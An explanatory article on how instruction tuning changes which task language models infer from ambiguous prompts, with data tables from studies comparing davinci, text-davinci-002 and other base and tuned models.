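# How instruction tuning changes the way language models resolve ambiguous prompts

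## What is an ambiguous prompt, and what is instruction tuning?

A language model is a program that takes text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which may be a word or part of one. The text a person supplies is the prompt, and a prompt is ambiguous when it fits more than one task. Suppose someone pastes in six restaurant reviews, each followed by a 1 or a 0, and then a seventh with no number. Every review marked 1 is favourable and ends in an exclamation mark, while every review marked 0 is unfavourable and ends in a full stop. The task could be to identify favourable reviews or to identify reviews that end in an exclamation mark. If the seventh review is favourable but ends in a full stop, the answer is 1 under the first task and 0 under the second, and the model has to output one of them.

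The two broad kinds of language model, base and instruction-tuned, may resolve ambiguous prompts differently. Developers train a base model only to predict text. They make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further on instructions paired with good responses, and sometimes on human ratings of the model's outputs. The early experiments on the difference used two OpenAI models. One is GPT-3, listed as davinci in OpenAI's catalogue, a base model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The other is text-davinci-002, a later instruction-tuned model from the InstructGPT line, which OpenAI announced in January 2022. The question is whether instruction tuning makes a model choose the task the user meant, or at least the customary one, more often than a base model does, and if so, what in the training is responsible.

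### A base model continues text

Developers train a base model on enormous amounts of text, mostly from the internet, by repeatedly adjusting its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. This procedure does not mark one piece of text as a request and another as the reply. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced InstructGPT, call the objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from doing what a user asks.

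OpenAI's own example is the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences," reproduced in lecture slides from Linköping University (2024). GPT-3 continued with four more requests for explanations to a six-year-old, on gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT answered that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back to earth for everyone to see. The Decoder, a technology news site, printed the same two outputs in its report on InstructGPT's release.

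As a continuation, GPT-3's output is perfectly good. A line like that could well open a worksheet or a list of essay topics, and the next line of such a document is another topic. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave this explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022): the model is "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage". (The Axios summary has GPT-3 explaining gravity and relativity to the child. In the published output it explains nothing at all; it only lists more things to explain.)

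A base model can still perform tasks if the prompt looks like the start of a document in which the answer comes next. Users usually do this with in-context examples, which are solved cases placed in the prompt. The model infers the task from them without any change to its parameters. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, use the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". This prompt is ambiguous, since "a physicist" would be an equally true ending, but the first two lines make a nationality the better guess.

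### Three kinds of ambiguity

The moon-landing prompt is ambiguous because it may not be a request, but anyone who reads it as one knows what the task is.

In the restaurant-review prompt, the format makes it obvious that a 1 or a 0 comes next, but the rule behind the numbers is unclear. This is task ambiguity, which *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) defines as more than one task being consistent with the instructions or the labelled examples. One of the paper's deliberately simple test sentences, "The duck is in the canyon", mentions both an animal and an outdoor place, so if the prompt labels it X, either could be the reason. An instruction that names the relevant property resolves the ambiguity. So does a labelled example with only one of the two properties, such as a sentence about a bear in a museum. An example like this, on which the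 competing tasks give different answers, is called a disambiguating example.

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, built prompts like the restaurant one from existing datasets. They call the property that a dataset's makers set out to label, such as sentiment, the default feature. A distractor feature is another property that happens to predict the same labels in the prompt, such as the final punctuation mark.

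Finally, a sentence can be ambiguous even when the task is clear. Tamkin and colleagues give the example "the nurse handed the doctor her phone". A reader asked whose phone it is understands the question but cannot answer it, because the sentence does not contain that information.

These kinds of ambiguity are worth separating because a model can improve on one and stay the same on another. Learning to answer requests does not by itself teach a model which rule lies behind six labelled reviews. Labelled examples are a fairly clean way to study task ambiguity because they largely remove the doubt about whether an answer should follow. Comparing two models by having people rate their answers does not separate the kinds of ambiguity.

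### How instruction tuning works

The simplest form of instruction tuning trains a model on existing datasets rewritten as instructions. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) at Google introduced the term in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, which describes how they tuned a base model of 137 billion parameters. They collected 62 datasets, sorted them into twelve groups by type of task, and wrote ten templates for each dataset. For example, a translation pair became the instruction "Please translate this sentence to French: 'The dog runs.'" with the French sentence as the response to learn. Up to three of the ten templates reversed the task, so a dataset for judging the sentiment of film reviews also yielded instructions to write a review. To test the tuned model, FLAN, on a type of task that was not in its tuning data, the researchers trained a separate copy with that whole group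 left out. With no examples in the prompt for either model, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

On French-to-English translation, the base model scored 7.2 with no examples in the prompt and 34.7 with five, measured in BLEU, which counts overlap with a human translation on a scale to 100. FLAN scored 35.5 with no examples. The base model could already translate about as well as FLAN, and either five examples or the tuning was enough to bring that ability out. The prompts differed, since the base model received templates suited to GPT-3 and FLAN received natural instructions. Still, because five examples closed the gap, the base model's low score looks much more like a failure to identify the task than a lack of French. On tests that involved finishing an incomplete sentence, which a base model does anyway, the tuning helped on only three of seven datasets.

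To test whether the instructions mattered or practice at many tasks was enough, Wei and colleagues also trained versions without instructions. A model tuned on bare inputs and outputs averaged 37.3 over four groups of unseen tasks. Putting the name of the task and dataset in front of each input raised the average to about 47, and FLAN, trained with instructions, reached 55.2. The wording of the instructions therefore matters in training. The benefit also depends on model size, since tuning made models of 8 billion parameters and below worse at unseen tasks.

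Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, ran a similar project at the same time with a model called T0. They observed that a base model is already trained on some tasks incidentally, because its web text includes forums with questions and answers and sites that list trivia questions with their solutions. T0 was trained on tasks explicitly, using prompts written by 36 contributors who were encouraged to vary their style. A typical template for judging whether one sentence follows from another reads "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?" T0 has 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as GPT-3, and it equalled or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from task types outside its training. Training on more prompts per dataset also made its scores depend less on how a question was worded.

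InstructGPT's training has three steps and starts from prompts that customers submitted to OpenAI's service. In the first step, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate these demonstrations. For the very first version, the contractors also had to write the prompts, because customers did not often send instructions to plain GPT-3, presumably because they had found that it followed them poorly. When the intention behind a prompt was unclear, the contractors inferred it as best they could or skipped the prompt.

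In the second step the contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts, and a separate, smaller network learned to predict the rankings. This reward model gives each output $y$ for a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. Its training works on pairs and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the output the contractor preferred, $y_l$ the one ranked lower, and $\sigma$ the function that turns log odds into a probability. The difference between two scores thus stands for the log odds that a contractor would prefer one output to the other. A ranking of nine outputs supplies 36 such pairs.

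The third step is reinforcement learning. The model writes a response to one of about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Pushed too far, this produces text that pleases the reward model and nobody else, so the quantity that training maximises includes a penalty:

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}.$$

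Here $\pi_{\text{RL}}$ is the probability of the response under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is its probability under the model from the first step, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes drift from that model. Training for the final version of InstructGPT also mixes in some ordinary next-token prediction, which prevents most of the drop in scores that the procedure otherwise causes on standard language tests.

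In 85% of comparisons, give or take 3 points, the contractors preferred the outputs of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3. This is limited evidence about how the models handle ambiguity. When Ouyang and colleagues added a prefix of examples to each GPT-3 prompt to put the model into an "instruction-following mode", InstructGPT's share fell to 71%. Parity is 50%, so the prefix closed about two fifths of the gap without changing any parameters, and a good part of that plausibly comes from making it clear that the text is a request. The rest may come from anything that raters care about, including accuracy, tone and obedience to length limits as well as the choice of the right task. The preference barely changed on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, which are mostly not phrased as instructions, so it was not an artefact of prompts that suited InstructGPT.

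The three steps together took less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). OpenAI suggests that the procedure "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, and the translation scores from FLAN are consistent with this. If OpenAI is right, tuning mainly changes which of a model's existing abilities a given prompt triggers, which depends on how the model weighs one task against another.

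### The odds between two tasks

A standard piece of probability theory, Bayes' rule, makes this weighing precise. Call the two candidate tasks $A$ and $B$. Then

$$\frac{P(A\mid\text{prompt})}{P(B\mid\text{prompt})}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(\text{prompt}\mid A)}{P(\text{prompt}\mid B)}.$$

After reading the prompt, the odds of one task over another equal the prior odds times how many times more likely the prompt is under the first task than the second. Xie and colleagues proposed that in-context learning implicitly does this kind of calculation, with the model inferring what kind of document the prompt comes from and predicting accordingly. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula with logarithms, so the prior and the evidence add instead of multiplying.

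In the restaurant review example, suppose a model's prior odds are 9 to 1 in favour of sentiment over punctuation. To allow for careless labelling, suppose it also assumes that each label has an 80% chance of matching the true task. The user then adds a disambiguating example, a favourable review that ends in a full stop and is labelled 0. That label has a probability of 0.8 if the task is punctuation and 0.2 if it is sentiment, so it is four times as likely under punctuation. The odds for sentiment therefore fall from 9 to 2.25, a probability of 69%. A second example of the same kind lowers them to 0.56, or 36%. The table shows the results for further examples, alongside those for a model whose prior odds are 99 to 1.

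| Disambiguating examples in the prompt | Probability of sentiment, prior odds 9 to 1 | Probability of sentiment, prior odds 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 99% |
| 1 | 69% | 96% |
| 2 | 36% | 86% |
| 3 | 12% | 61% |
| 4 | 3% | 28% |

(These numbers are invented for the purpose; nobody measured them in a model.)

Examples that fit both tasks don't change the odds between them. A favourable review with an exclamation mark and the label 1 has a probability of 0.8 under either task, so it multiplies the odds by one. A user could add a thousand such examples, and the first model would still be at 90%. The theory of Xie and colleagues has the same limit. They prove, for an idealised kind of training text, that a model will find the right task as examples accumulate, but only if every rival task is sufficiently distinguishable from it. When a rival predicts the same labels throughout the prompt,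 the prior determines which task the model favours.

The table also shows how easily a test can miss a difference between models. If each model outputs its most probable label, the 90% and 99% models give the same answer to the original prompt. Their answers differ only when the user adds examples favoring the other label, because the 90% model needs two examples to switch and the 99% model needs four.

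Researchers dispute how closely real models follow the formula, and the newest evidence is mixed. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested how models update their beliefs from evidence in the prompt and reports that they generally violate Bayes' rule. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences from 40 random processes with hidden states. They then tried to read off, from the models' internal activations, the probabilities that an ideal Bayesian observer would assign to those states. A linear readout recovered these probabilities well, explaining 83% to 99% of the variation at the best layer. The two results need not conflict, because a model may hold roughly the right probabilities internally and still give answers inconsistent with them.

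In one known departure from the formula, each further example adds less evidence than the one before. Bigelow and colleagues model the evidence from $N$ examples as growing with $N^{1-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. *Belief or Circuitry* (2026) uses the same form to derive the number of examples at which a model switches from one hypothesis to the other. The diminishing evidence delays the switch most when the prior is strong. With $\alpha$ at one half, the model with prior odds of 9 to 1 switches at the third example instead of the second, while the model at 99 to 1 switches at the eleventh instead of the fourth.

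So the formula is best taken as a way of keeping accounts. It also brings out that "instruction tuning changes how a model resolves ambiguity" could mean at least three things. Separate the evidence into the part that comes from instructions and the part that comes from examples, and let each have a weight:

$$\log\text{odds}=\log\text{prior odds}+a\,I+b\,E.$$

$I$ is the log of how many times better the instructions fit sentiment than punctuation, and $E$ is the same quantity for the examples. An ideal reasoner has $a=b=1$. Tuning may change the prior, the weight $a$ on instructions, or the weight $b$ on examples, and different combinations of these changes can produce similar results in a single test. For example, one model might have prior odds of 99 to 1 for sentiment and full weights, while another has prior odds of 9 to 1 and gives examples half weight. If each disambiguating example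 shifts the odds toward punctuation by a factor of four in the first model, it shifts them by a factor of two in the second. After four such examples, the probability of sentiment is 28% in the first model and 36% in the second.

An instruction distinguishes the model with the strong prior from the model that discounts examples. Suppose the user replaces the four examples with the sentence "label the reviews by their final punctuation mark", and this sentence is thirty times more likely if the task is punctuation than if it is sentiment. The first model still assigns sentiment a probability of 77%. The second doesn't discount instructions, so its probability for sentiment drops to 23%.

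This arithmetic leaves out what the user wants. A default interpretation is the reading a model adopts when the prompt does not settle the matter, and it may not be what the user meant. Si and colleagues point out that a user could have intended either feature as the task. Someone tidying a file of reviews, for example, may want to find the exclamation marks. They found that text-davinci-002 leans towards default features more consistently than davinci does, which helps users who meant the default and hurts users who meant the other feature. InstructGPT's training data has the same problem. The contractors who judged what a prompt meant had not written it, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that they may have misread what the customer intended.

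## When examples fit two tasks, which task does each model choose?

Si and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of davinci and text-davinci-002 on prompts of this kind in January 2023. Both models are old, and the results describe one early family of models, but nobody seems to have published the same test on a newer pair.

In one of the study's prompts, every review labelled 1 praises a film and every review labelled 0 complains about a restaurant, so the labels could stand for sentiment or topic. The researchers then gave the model reviews on which the two rules disagree. A review that praises a restaurant should get a 1 if the rule is sentiment and a 0 if the rule is topic, and a complaint about a film should get the opposite labels.

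### How the experiment worked

Each prompt contained 16 examples in random order, eight labelled 1 and eight labelled 0, and both features predicted all 16 labels. The format was bare: the word "Input:", the text, the word "Label:" and the digit. Si and colleagues left out any instruction, and they avoided labels such as "positive" or "movie", which would have given the task away. Since the examples favour neither task, the answers should mostly reflect the model's prior. (That holds only if the model can read both features. A model that is bad at one of them may follow the other for that reason alone, an objection that bears on davinci in particular.)

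For each pair of features, the researchers drew three sets of 16 examples and averaged the results over 1,200 test examples. The correct label for half of the test examples was 1 under the default feature and 0 under the distractor, and the other half had the reverse.

Language models also tend to repeat the label that is more common in a prompt, or the one that came last. Equal numbers of each label and a random order reduce these biases, and label calibration corrects for some of what remains. It estimates how strongly the model favours 1 over 0 regardless of the text, and adjusts the probabilities to cancel this bias. The model's answer is then the label with the higher adjusted probability.

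The measure is h-accuracy, the share of test examples on which the model answers as a feature $h$ would:

$$h\text{-accuracy}=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{test}}}\mathbb{1}[f(x)=h(x)].$$

Here $D_{\text{test}}$ is the set of test examples, $f(x)$ is the model's answer to example $x$, and $h(x)$ is the label the feature assigns to $x$. The term in the sum is 1 when $f(x) = h(x)$ and 0 otherwise.

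Suppose the test consists of four reviews praising restaurants and four complaining about films. A model labels three of the restaurant reviews 1 and three of the film reviews 0. Six of its eight answers match sentiment, so its h-accuracy for sentiment is 75%. The other two match topic, so its h-accuracy for topic is 25%. The two scores always add to 100% because there are only two labels and the features disagree on every test example.

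### The datasets and the scores

Si and colleagues used data from four kinds of classification task. For sentiment, they combined film reviews from IMDb with restaurant and service reviews from Yelp. For toxicity, they used CivilComments, a collection of comments with human ratings.

The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence entails another, meaning that the second follows from the first. For example, "a woman is playing the cello" entails "a woman is playing an instrument", but not the reverse. The sentence pairs come from several genres, including government documents, fiction and telephone conversations, so genre can serve as a distractor. BoolQ pairs a passage with a yes-or-no question about it, and the default feature is the correct answer.

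The table lists the distractors and gives the percentage of test examples on which each model followed the default feature. On the remaining examples, the model followed the distractor.

| Default feature (dataset) | Distractor feature | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (IMDb and Yelp) | Topic: film or restaurant | 56.1 | 92.4 |
| Sentiment | Words in capitals | 92.0 | 98.4 |
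| Sentiment | Contains "food" or "nice" | 95.5 | 97.8 |
| Sentiment | Final punctuation mark | 98.3 | 99.1 |
| Sentiment | Length | 98.4 | 98.6 |
| **Sentiment, average** | | 89.3 | 97.3 |
| Toxicity (CivilComments) | Gender or sexuality mentioned | 47.9 | 45.9 |
| Toxicity | Race mentioned | 53.0 | 50.9 |
| Toxicity | Religion mentioned | 51.4 | 42.0 |
| Toxicity | Length | 36.6 | 45.9 |
| Toxicity | Words in capitals | 32.4 | 48.8 |
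| **Toxicity, average** | | 45.8 | 45.9 |
| Entailment (MultiNLI) | Genre: government or fiction | 12.1 | 71.3 |
| Entailment | Genre: government or telephone | 10.9 | 60.5 |
| Entailment | All words of the second sentence appear in the first | 30.5 | 60.8 |
| Entailment | Second sentence shorter or longer than the first | 47.7 | 72.7 |
| Entailment | Second sentence contains a negation | 58.1 | 65.3 |
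| **Entailment, average** | | 31.9 | 66.1 |
| Correct answer (BoolQ) | Question asks whether two things are the same | 34.0 | 68.0 |
| Correct answer | Length of passage | 37.8 | 74.6 |
| Correct answer | Question word: "is/was" or "do/does/did" | 39.8 | 79.7 |
| Correct answer | All words of the question appear in the passage | 41.1 | 71.3 |
| **Correct answer, average** | | 38.2 | 73.4 |

(Some rows merge several distractors, such as the words "food" and "nice", so an average is not always the plain mean of the rows above it.)

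Across all pairs of features combined, text-davinci-002 followed the default on 69.5% of test examples and davinci on 53.1%. The gap varies widely between datasets, and there is no gap on toxicity.

On the reviews, both models nearly always chose sentiment, except when the distractor was topic, as in the study's opening example. With that distractor, text-davinci-002 scored 92.4% for sentiment, while davinci scored 56.1%, close to an even split. Topic accounts for about three quarters of the difference between the models' averages on the reviews. Without it, the averages would be 98.3% for text-davinci-002 and 95.9% for davinci.

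The models differ much more clearly on the two datasets of paired texts. When the choice was between entailment and genre (government documents versus fiction), davinci chose genre on 87.9% of the test examples and text-davinci-002 on 28.7%. For word overlap, the figures were 69.5% and 39.2%. On BoolQ, davinci favored the distractor in all four cases, following it in 59% to 66% of its answers, while text-davinci-002 more strongly favored the question, answering it correctly 68% to 80% of the time.

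Si and colleagues summarise davinci's behaviour on these two datasets as a preference for shallow features. That summary is fair for BoolQ but fits MultiNLI less well. On MultiNLI, davinci split almost evenly between entailment and sentence length, and it leaned slightly towards entailment over negation, a very shallow feature. Its strongest preference by far was for genre, which Si and colleagues class as a simple semantic feature. Topic, the only distractor that competed with sentiment in the reviews, is a similar kind of feature.

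Another reading of the numbers is that davinci responds to the kind of text it is given. This would fit a model that has only learned to continue documents, and it is roughly what Xie and colleagues' theory describes. But it is a guess made after seeing the results, and it rests on three of the nineteen distractors. Si and colleagues reach no conclusion about where the preferences come from.

On toxicity, the averages are nearly identical (45.8% and 45.9%), and Si and colleagues see no clear preference in either model. Davinci did, though, follow capital letters on 67.6% of the test examples and length on 63.4%, a stronger preference than it showed on most of BoolQ. Text-davinci-002 stayed within two points of an even split on capitals and within about four on length. It was furthest from an even split on religion, which it followed 58% of the time. The only three rows in which davinci followed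 the default more often than text-davinci-002 are in the toxicity results, for distractors that concern the group a comment mentions.

### What a score near 50% can mean

A score near 50% can have several causes. The model may have detected both tasks without consistently favouring either. Because the test set is balanced, a model that answers 1 to everything also scores exactly 50%, though calibration makes this less likely. A model that detects neither feature and guesses will score near 50% too. So will one that follows sentiment after one set of 16 examples and topic after another, because the published figure is an average over three sets.

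The model may also follow some third rule. For *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023), Mueller, Webson and colleagues gave models eight statements and the corresponding questions, which fitted two rules: move the main auxiliary verb to the front, or move whichever auxiliary comes first. The test sentences separated the rules, as in "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks". The correct question begins with "Haven't", but a model that moves the first auxiliary begins with "Have". When models got such sentences wrong, they had typically moved whichever auxiliary was not negated. This third rule contradicted the examples in the prompt, where half of the verbs were negated.

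Mueller and colleagues also tested each model on new sentences that fitted both rules, where any model that had learned either rule would do well. Eight of the ten models passed. Si and colleagues did not run a check like this. On the toxicity prompts, it would have shown whether davinci and text-davinci-002 had learned either feature.

Scores far from 50% are easier to interpret. If davinci's answers match genre on 88% of 1,200 examples, the model must be responding to genre or to something closely correlated with it. We can't tell from its 12% for entailment whether it is able to judge entailment. With 1,200 examples, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.4 points from sampling, and using only three sets of examples adds more uncertainty. The 7-point gap between the models on negation is therefore much weaker evidence than the 59-point gap on government documents and fiction.

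Even a very high score doesn't show how strong the preference is, as with the invented 90% and 99% models. The prior odds behind davinci's 98.3% against punctuation and text-davinci-002's 99.1% could be very different, even though the scores are close.

### Why the dataset's own label counts as the default

Nothing in these prompts makes entailment a better answer than genre. Entailment is the default only because MultiNLI was created for that task. Si and colleagues built the distractors from other information in the datasets or from simple rules such as counting words. A librarian who wanted to separate government documents from novels could have written the same 16 examples. For the librarian, davinci would have been the better model, at 87.9% against 28.7%.

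The term "default feature" therefore describes the dataset, and a model may adopt a different interpretation by default. For text-davinci-002, the model's default interpretation matches the default feature on three of the four datasets. On MultiNLI and BoolQ, davinci usually adopts the distractor instead.

It is debatable how well the dataset's label represents what people usually mean. The case is strong for reviews, since someone who labels reviews with ones and zeros is probably recording whether they are good or bad. It is also fairly strong for BoolQ, because a passage followed by a question suggests that the task is to answer the question. It seems weaker for MultiNLI. Few people outside linguistics and computer science have ever sorted pairs of sentences by whether one entails the other, and someone shown 16 unexplained pairs might well notice first that half of them sound like government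 reports. Si and colleagues did not test people on the prompts, so there is no human score to compare with the models' scores.

This limits what the experiment can show about intended and customary tasks. It measures agreement with tasks customary among researchers who build language datasets. Instruction tuning often includes the same kinds of task, and Si and colleagues suggest that text-davinci-002 may have been trained on similar ones.

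### Later experiments

Si and colleagues suggested OPT and BLOOM as other base models to test in a follow-up. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on an open-weight base model and the instruction-tuned model made from it. Using such a pair would remove the main weakness of the original comparison, which is that davinci and text-davinci-002 also differed in their pretraining data.

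One of the original reasons for using GPT-3 was that smaller models often did no better than chance on tasks like entailment. That is no longer much of an obstacle. In Mueller and colleagues' inference test, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, an open base model, did about as well as Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM.

The same test compares two pairs of base and tuned models that are better matched than Si and colleagues' pair. The first pair is code-davinci-002, a base model trained on prose and source code, and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI made from it. The second is PaLM and Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version. Each prompt had eight examples from MultiNLI, and the test pairs came from HANS, a dataset designed to catch models that judge entailment by surface resemblance. For example, "The lawyer was advised by the actor" shares nearly all its words with "The lawyer advised the actor"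 but does not entail it. A model that relies on resemblance will answer yes to every pair in HANS, so it will be right only when the second sentence follows from the first.

| Model | Correct when the second sentence follows | Correct when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 (base) | 92% | 81% |
| text-davinci-002 (tuned) | 72% | 91% |
| PaLM (base) | 98% | 60% |
| Flan-PaLM (tuned) | 100% | 39% |

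In the right-hand column, text-davinci-002 does better than its untuned counterpart, but Flan-PaLM does a good deal worse than PaLM. This suggests that tuning does not generally move models away from surface features and towards entailment. On pairs such as "If the artist slept, the doctor ran" and "The artist slept", Flan-PaLM correctly answered "no" only 3% of the time, compared with 27% for PaLM.

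Even the improvement in text-davinci-002 is doubtful, because the model became more likely to say no in general. It answered yes 40.5% of the time, compared with 55.5% for code-davinci-002. Flan-PaLM answered yes more often than its base model, 80.5% of the time compared with 69%. With the two columns weighted equally, both tuned models were less accurate than their base models, text-davinci-002 by 5 points and Flan-PaLM by 9.5. Code-davinci-002 also did better than any of the tuned GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models at turning statements into questions.

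These results don't contradict Si and colleagues, because the model in the inference test did not have to work out that entailment was the task. The prompts stated the task by putting the question "Is it definitely true that…?" before the second sentence, and the labels were "yes" and "no". The results do count against the broader idea that instruction tuning makes a model less prone to every kind of shortcut.

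Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, did compare open models with their instruction-tuned versions, using Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They tested whether a model labels a new sentence like an earlier example with similar wording or one with similar meaning. For the test sentence "The actor's performance is truly mesmerizing," the prompt contained a paraphrase about a portrayal that captivates the audience (labeled "s"), a near copy in which the performance was "truly forgettable" (labeled "l") and a random sentence for comparison (labeled "b"). The researchers recorded which letter the model gave to the test sentence. They made 20 such sets for each of four datasets, covering sentiment, emotion, question type and hate speech.

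All the models, base and tuned, chose the paraphrase's label more often than the near copy's, and the instruction-tuned models tended to favour the paraphrase. Zhao and colleagues suggest that tuning makes models put more emphasis on meaning. The result is consistent with text-davinci-002's results on MultiNLI and BoolQ, and here the tuned and untuned versions of each model share their pretraining.

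It is a weaker test of task choice, though, because copying the label of the most similar example is different from inferring a rule that covers all the examples. Each letter also kept the same role throughout, so a model biased toward the letter "s" would appear to attend to meaning. The prompts could also be read a third way, as a sequence to continue. When each kind of sentence appeared only once, with labels such as "a", "b" and "c", models were likely to continue with "d". Zhao and colleagues repeated each example three times to discourage this, but some models still gave answers outside the three labels.

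*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the same contrast in models' internal representations, testing how well base and instruction-tuned models capture meaning when it conflicts with the wording. The two kinds of model perform almost identically up to about the middle layer, after which the tuned models improve faster. Errors caused by wording remain common even in the upper layers, which the study attributes to what the models learned in pretraining. If tuning acts mainly on the later layers, a tuned model would still carry the information that led davinci to choose word overlap, but would give it less weight in the answer. The study did not give its models a choice between two tasks, so it cannot confirm that this happened in text-davinci-002.

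## Can a user's words move a model off its default?

If a user wants a model to find exclamation marks and it classifies sentiment instead, the user will usually try to make the prompt clearer. Si and colleagues tested four ways to do this in the second half of their study. They applied each one separately to davinci and text-davinci-002, targeting first the default feature and then the distractor, and measured how much h-accuracy rose for the targeted feature.

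### One prompt in five forms

The table shows the baseline and the four changes for a user who wants reviews sorted by their final punctuation mark. (The reviews are invented. The wording around them follows the study.)

| Form | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Input: Lovely food and kind staff! Label: 1 |
| Label words | Input: Lovely food and kind staff! Label: End punctuation? other |
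| Instruction | A request to predict whether each review ends in an exclamation mark (1) or a full stop (0), followed by the baseline examples |
| Explanations | Input: Lovely food and kind staff! Label: The review ends with an exclamation mark. Therefore, the answer is 1 |
| Disambiguating examples | The baseline format, with eight of the 16 examples replaced by ones such as: Input: Cold soup and rude staff! Label: 1 |

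To steer the model towards sentiment, the prompt uses "positive" and "negative" as the label words. In the explanation form, the model also writes an explanation for the test review before answering. In the last form, sentiment gives the wrong label for all eight new examples, so a model that relies on it is wrong about half of the examples in the prompt, while punctuation still gives the right label for every example.

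### The average effect

The first row gives the percentage of test examples on which each model followed the intended feature without any help. The other rows give the change in percentage points.

| | Towards default, davinci | Towards default, text-davinci-002 | Towards distractor, davinci | Towards distractor, text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 39.5 | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.5 |
| Label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
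| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Disambiguating examples | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

Each model's two baselines don't add to 100 (davinci's add to 86.4) because they cover different data. Both models already chose sentiment on nearly all the reviews, which left little room to steer them further towards it, so Si and colleagues dropped the reviews from the "towards default" columns and kept them in the others. On the three remaining datasets, davinci followed the distractor 60.5% of the time and text-davinci-002 40.9%.

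The models differ most clearly in the instruction row. Telling davinci which feature to use had almost no effect, and when the feature was the distractor, davinci used it slightly less on average. When davinci was asked to sort reviews by whether they came from a film site or a restaurant site, its use of topic fell from 43.9% to 22.4%. One guess is that a model that continues text treats a sentence about predicting reviews mostly as more text about reviews. Text-davinci-002 used the named feature more, whichever one it was. This is decent evidence that the tuned model has a larger weight on instructions ($a$ in the odds formula). The evidence on the weight on examples ($b$) is less clear, because disambiguating examples shifted davinci more than text-davinci-002 in one direction and less in the other.

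text-davinci-002's gains towards the distractor look large partly because it started so low. When a user stated the rule and supplied 16 examples that all obeyed it, the model applied the rule in only 54.7% of the cases where it mattered. Explanations worked best, at 64.3%.

### Where steering fails

These averages combine cases of near-total success and complete failure. The next table gives the percentage of test examples on which text-davinci-002 followed the distractor when the researchers steered it to do so.

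| Distractor | Label words used | Baseline | Label words | Instruction | Explanations | Disambiguating examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews: topic | movie / other | 7.6 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 73.6 | 99.3 |
| Reviews: length | short / long | 1.4 | 72.3 | 18.9 | 57.4 | 23.9 |
| Reviews: punctuation | other / period | 0.9 | 3.4 | about 15 | 49.5 | 2.0 |
| MultiNLI: government or fiction | government / fiction | 28.7 | 95.5 | 70.7 | 76.4 | 66.0 |
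| MultiNLI: length | yes / no | 27.3 | 22.8 | 34.1 | 53.8 | 40.1 |
| MultiNLI: word overlap | yes / no | 39.2 | 36.0 | 35.4 | 42.3 | 51.9 |
| BoolQ: question word | be / do | 20.3 | 99.9 | 16.5 | 60.6 | 31.1 |
| BoolQ: length | long / short | 25.4 | 64.0 | 48.5 | 50.1 | 37.9 |
| BoolQ: word overlap | yes / no | 28.7 | 21.5 | 30.7 | 35.5 | 33.9 |

Label words raised the use of genre by 66.8 points and lowered the use of word overlap in MultiNLI by 3.2 points. Si and colleagues conclude that models are hard to steer towards features unrelated to meaning, such as length and overlap, under all conditions, but their results for length don't quite support this. The labels "short" and "long" raised text-davinci-002's use of length from 1.4% to 72.3% on the reviews, and "long" and "short" raised it from 25.4% to 64.0% on BoolQ.

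The choice of label words probably explains much of the difference between distractors. For overlap, the label was "yes" or "no" after the short question "Overlap?". But "yes" and "no" are also natural answers to a BoolQ question or an entailment judgement, so these labels point to the default at least as strongly as to the distractor. On the two datasets of paired texts, none of the five distractors with yes-or-no labels gained more than 6 points, while every distractor with its own label words gained at least 38. Overlap also resisted the other changes, though, and Si and colleagues suggest that it is harder for models to recognise, which is plausible because recognising it requires checking one sentence against another word by word.

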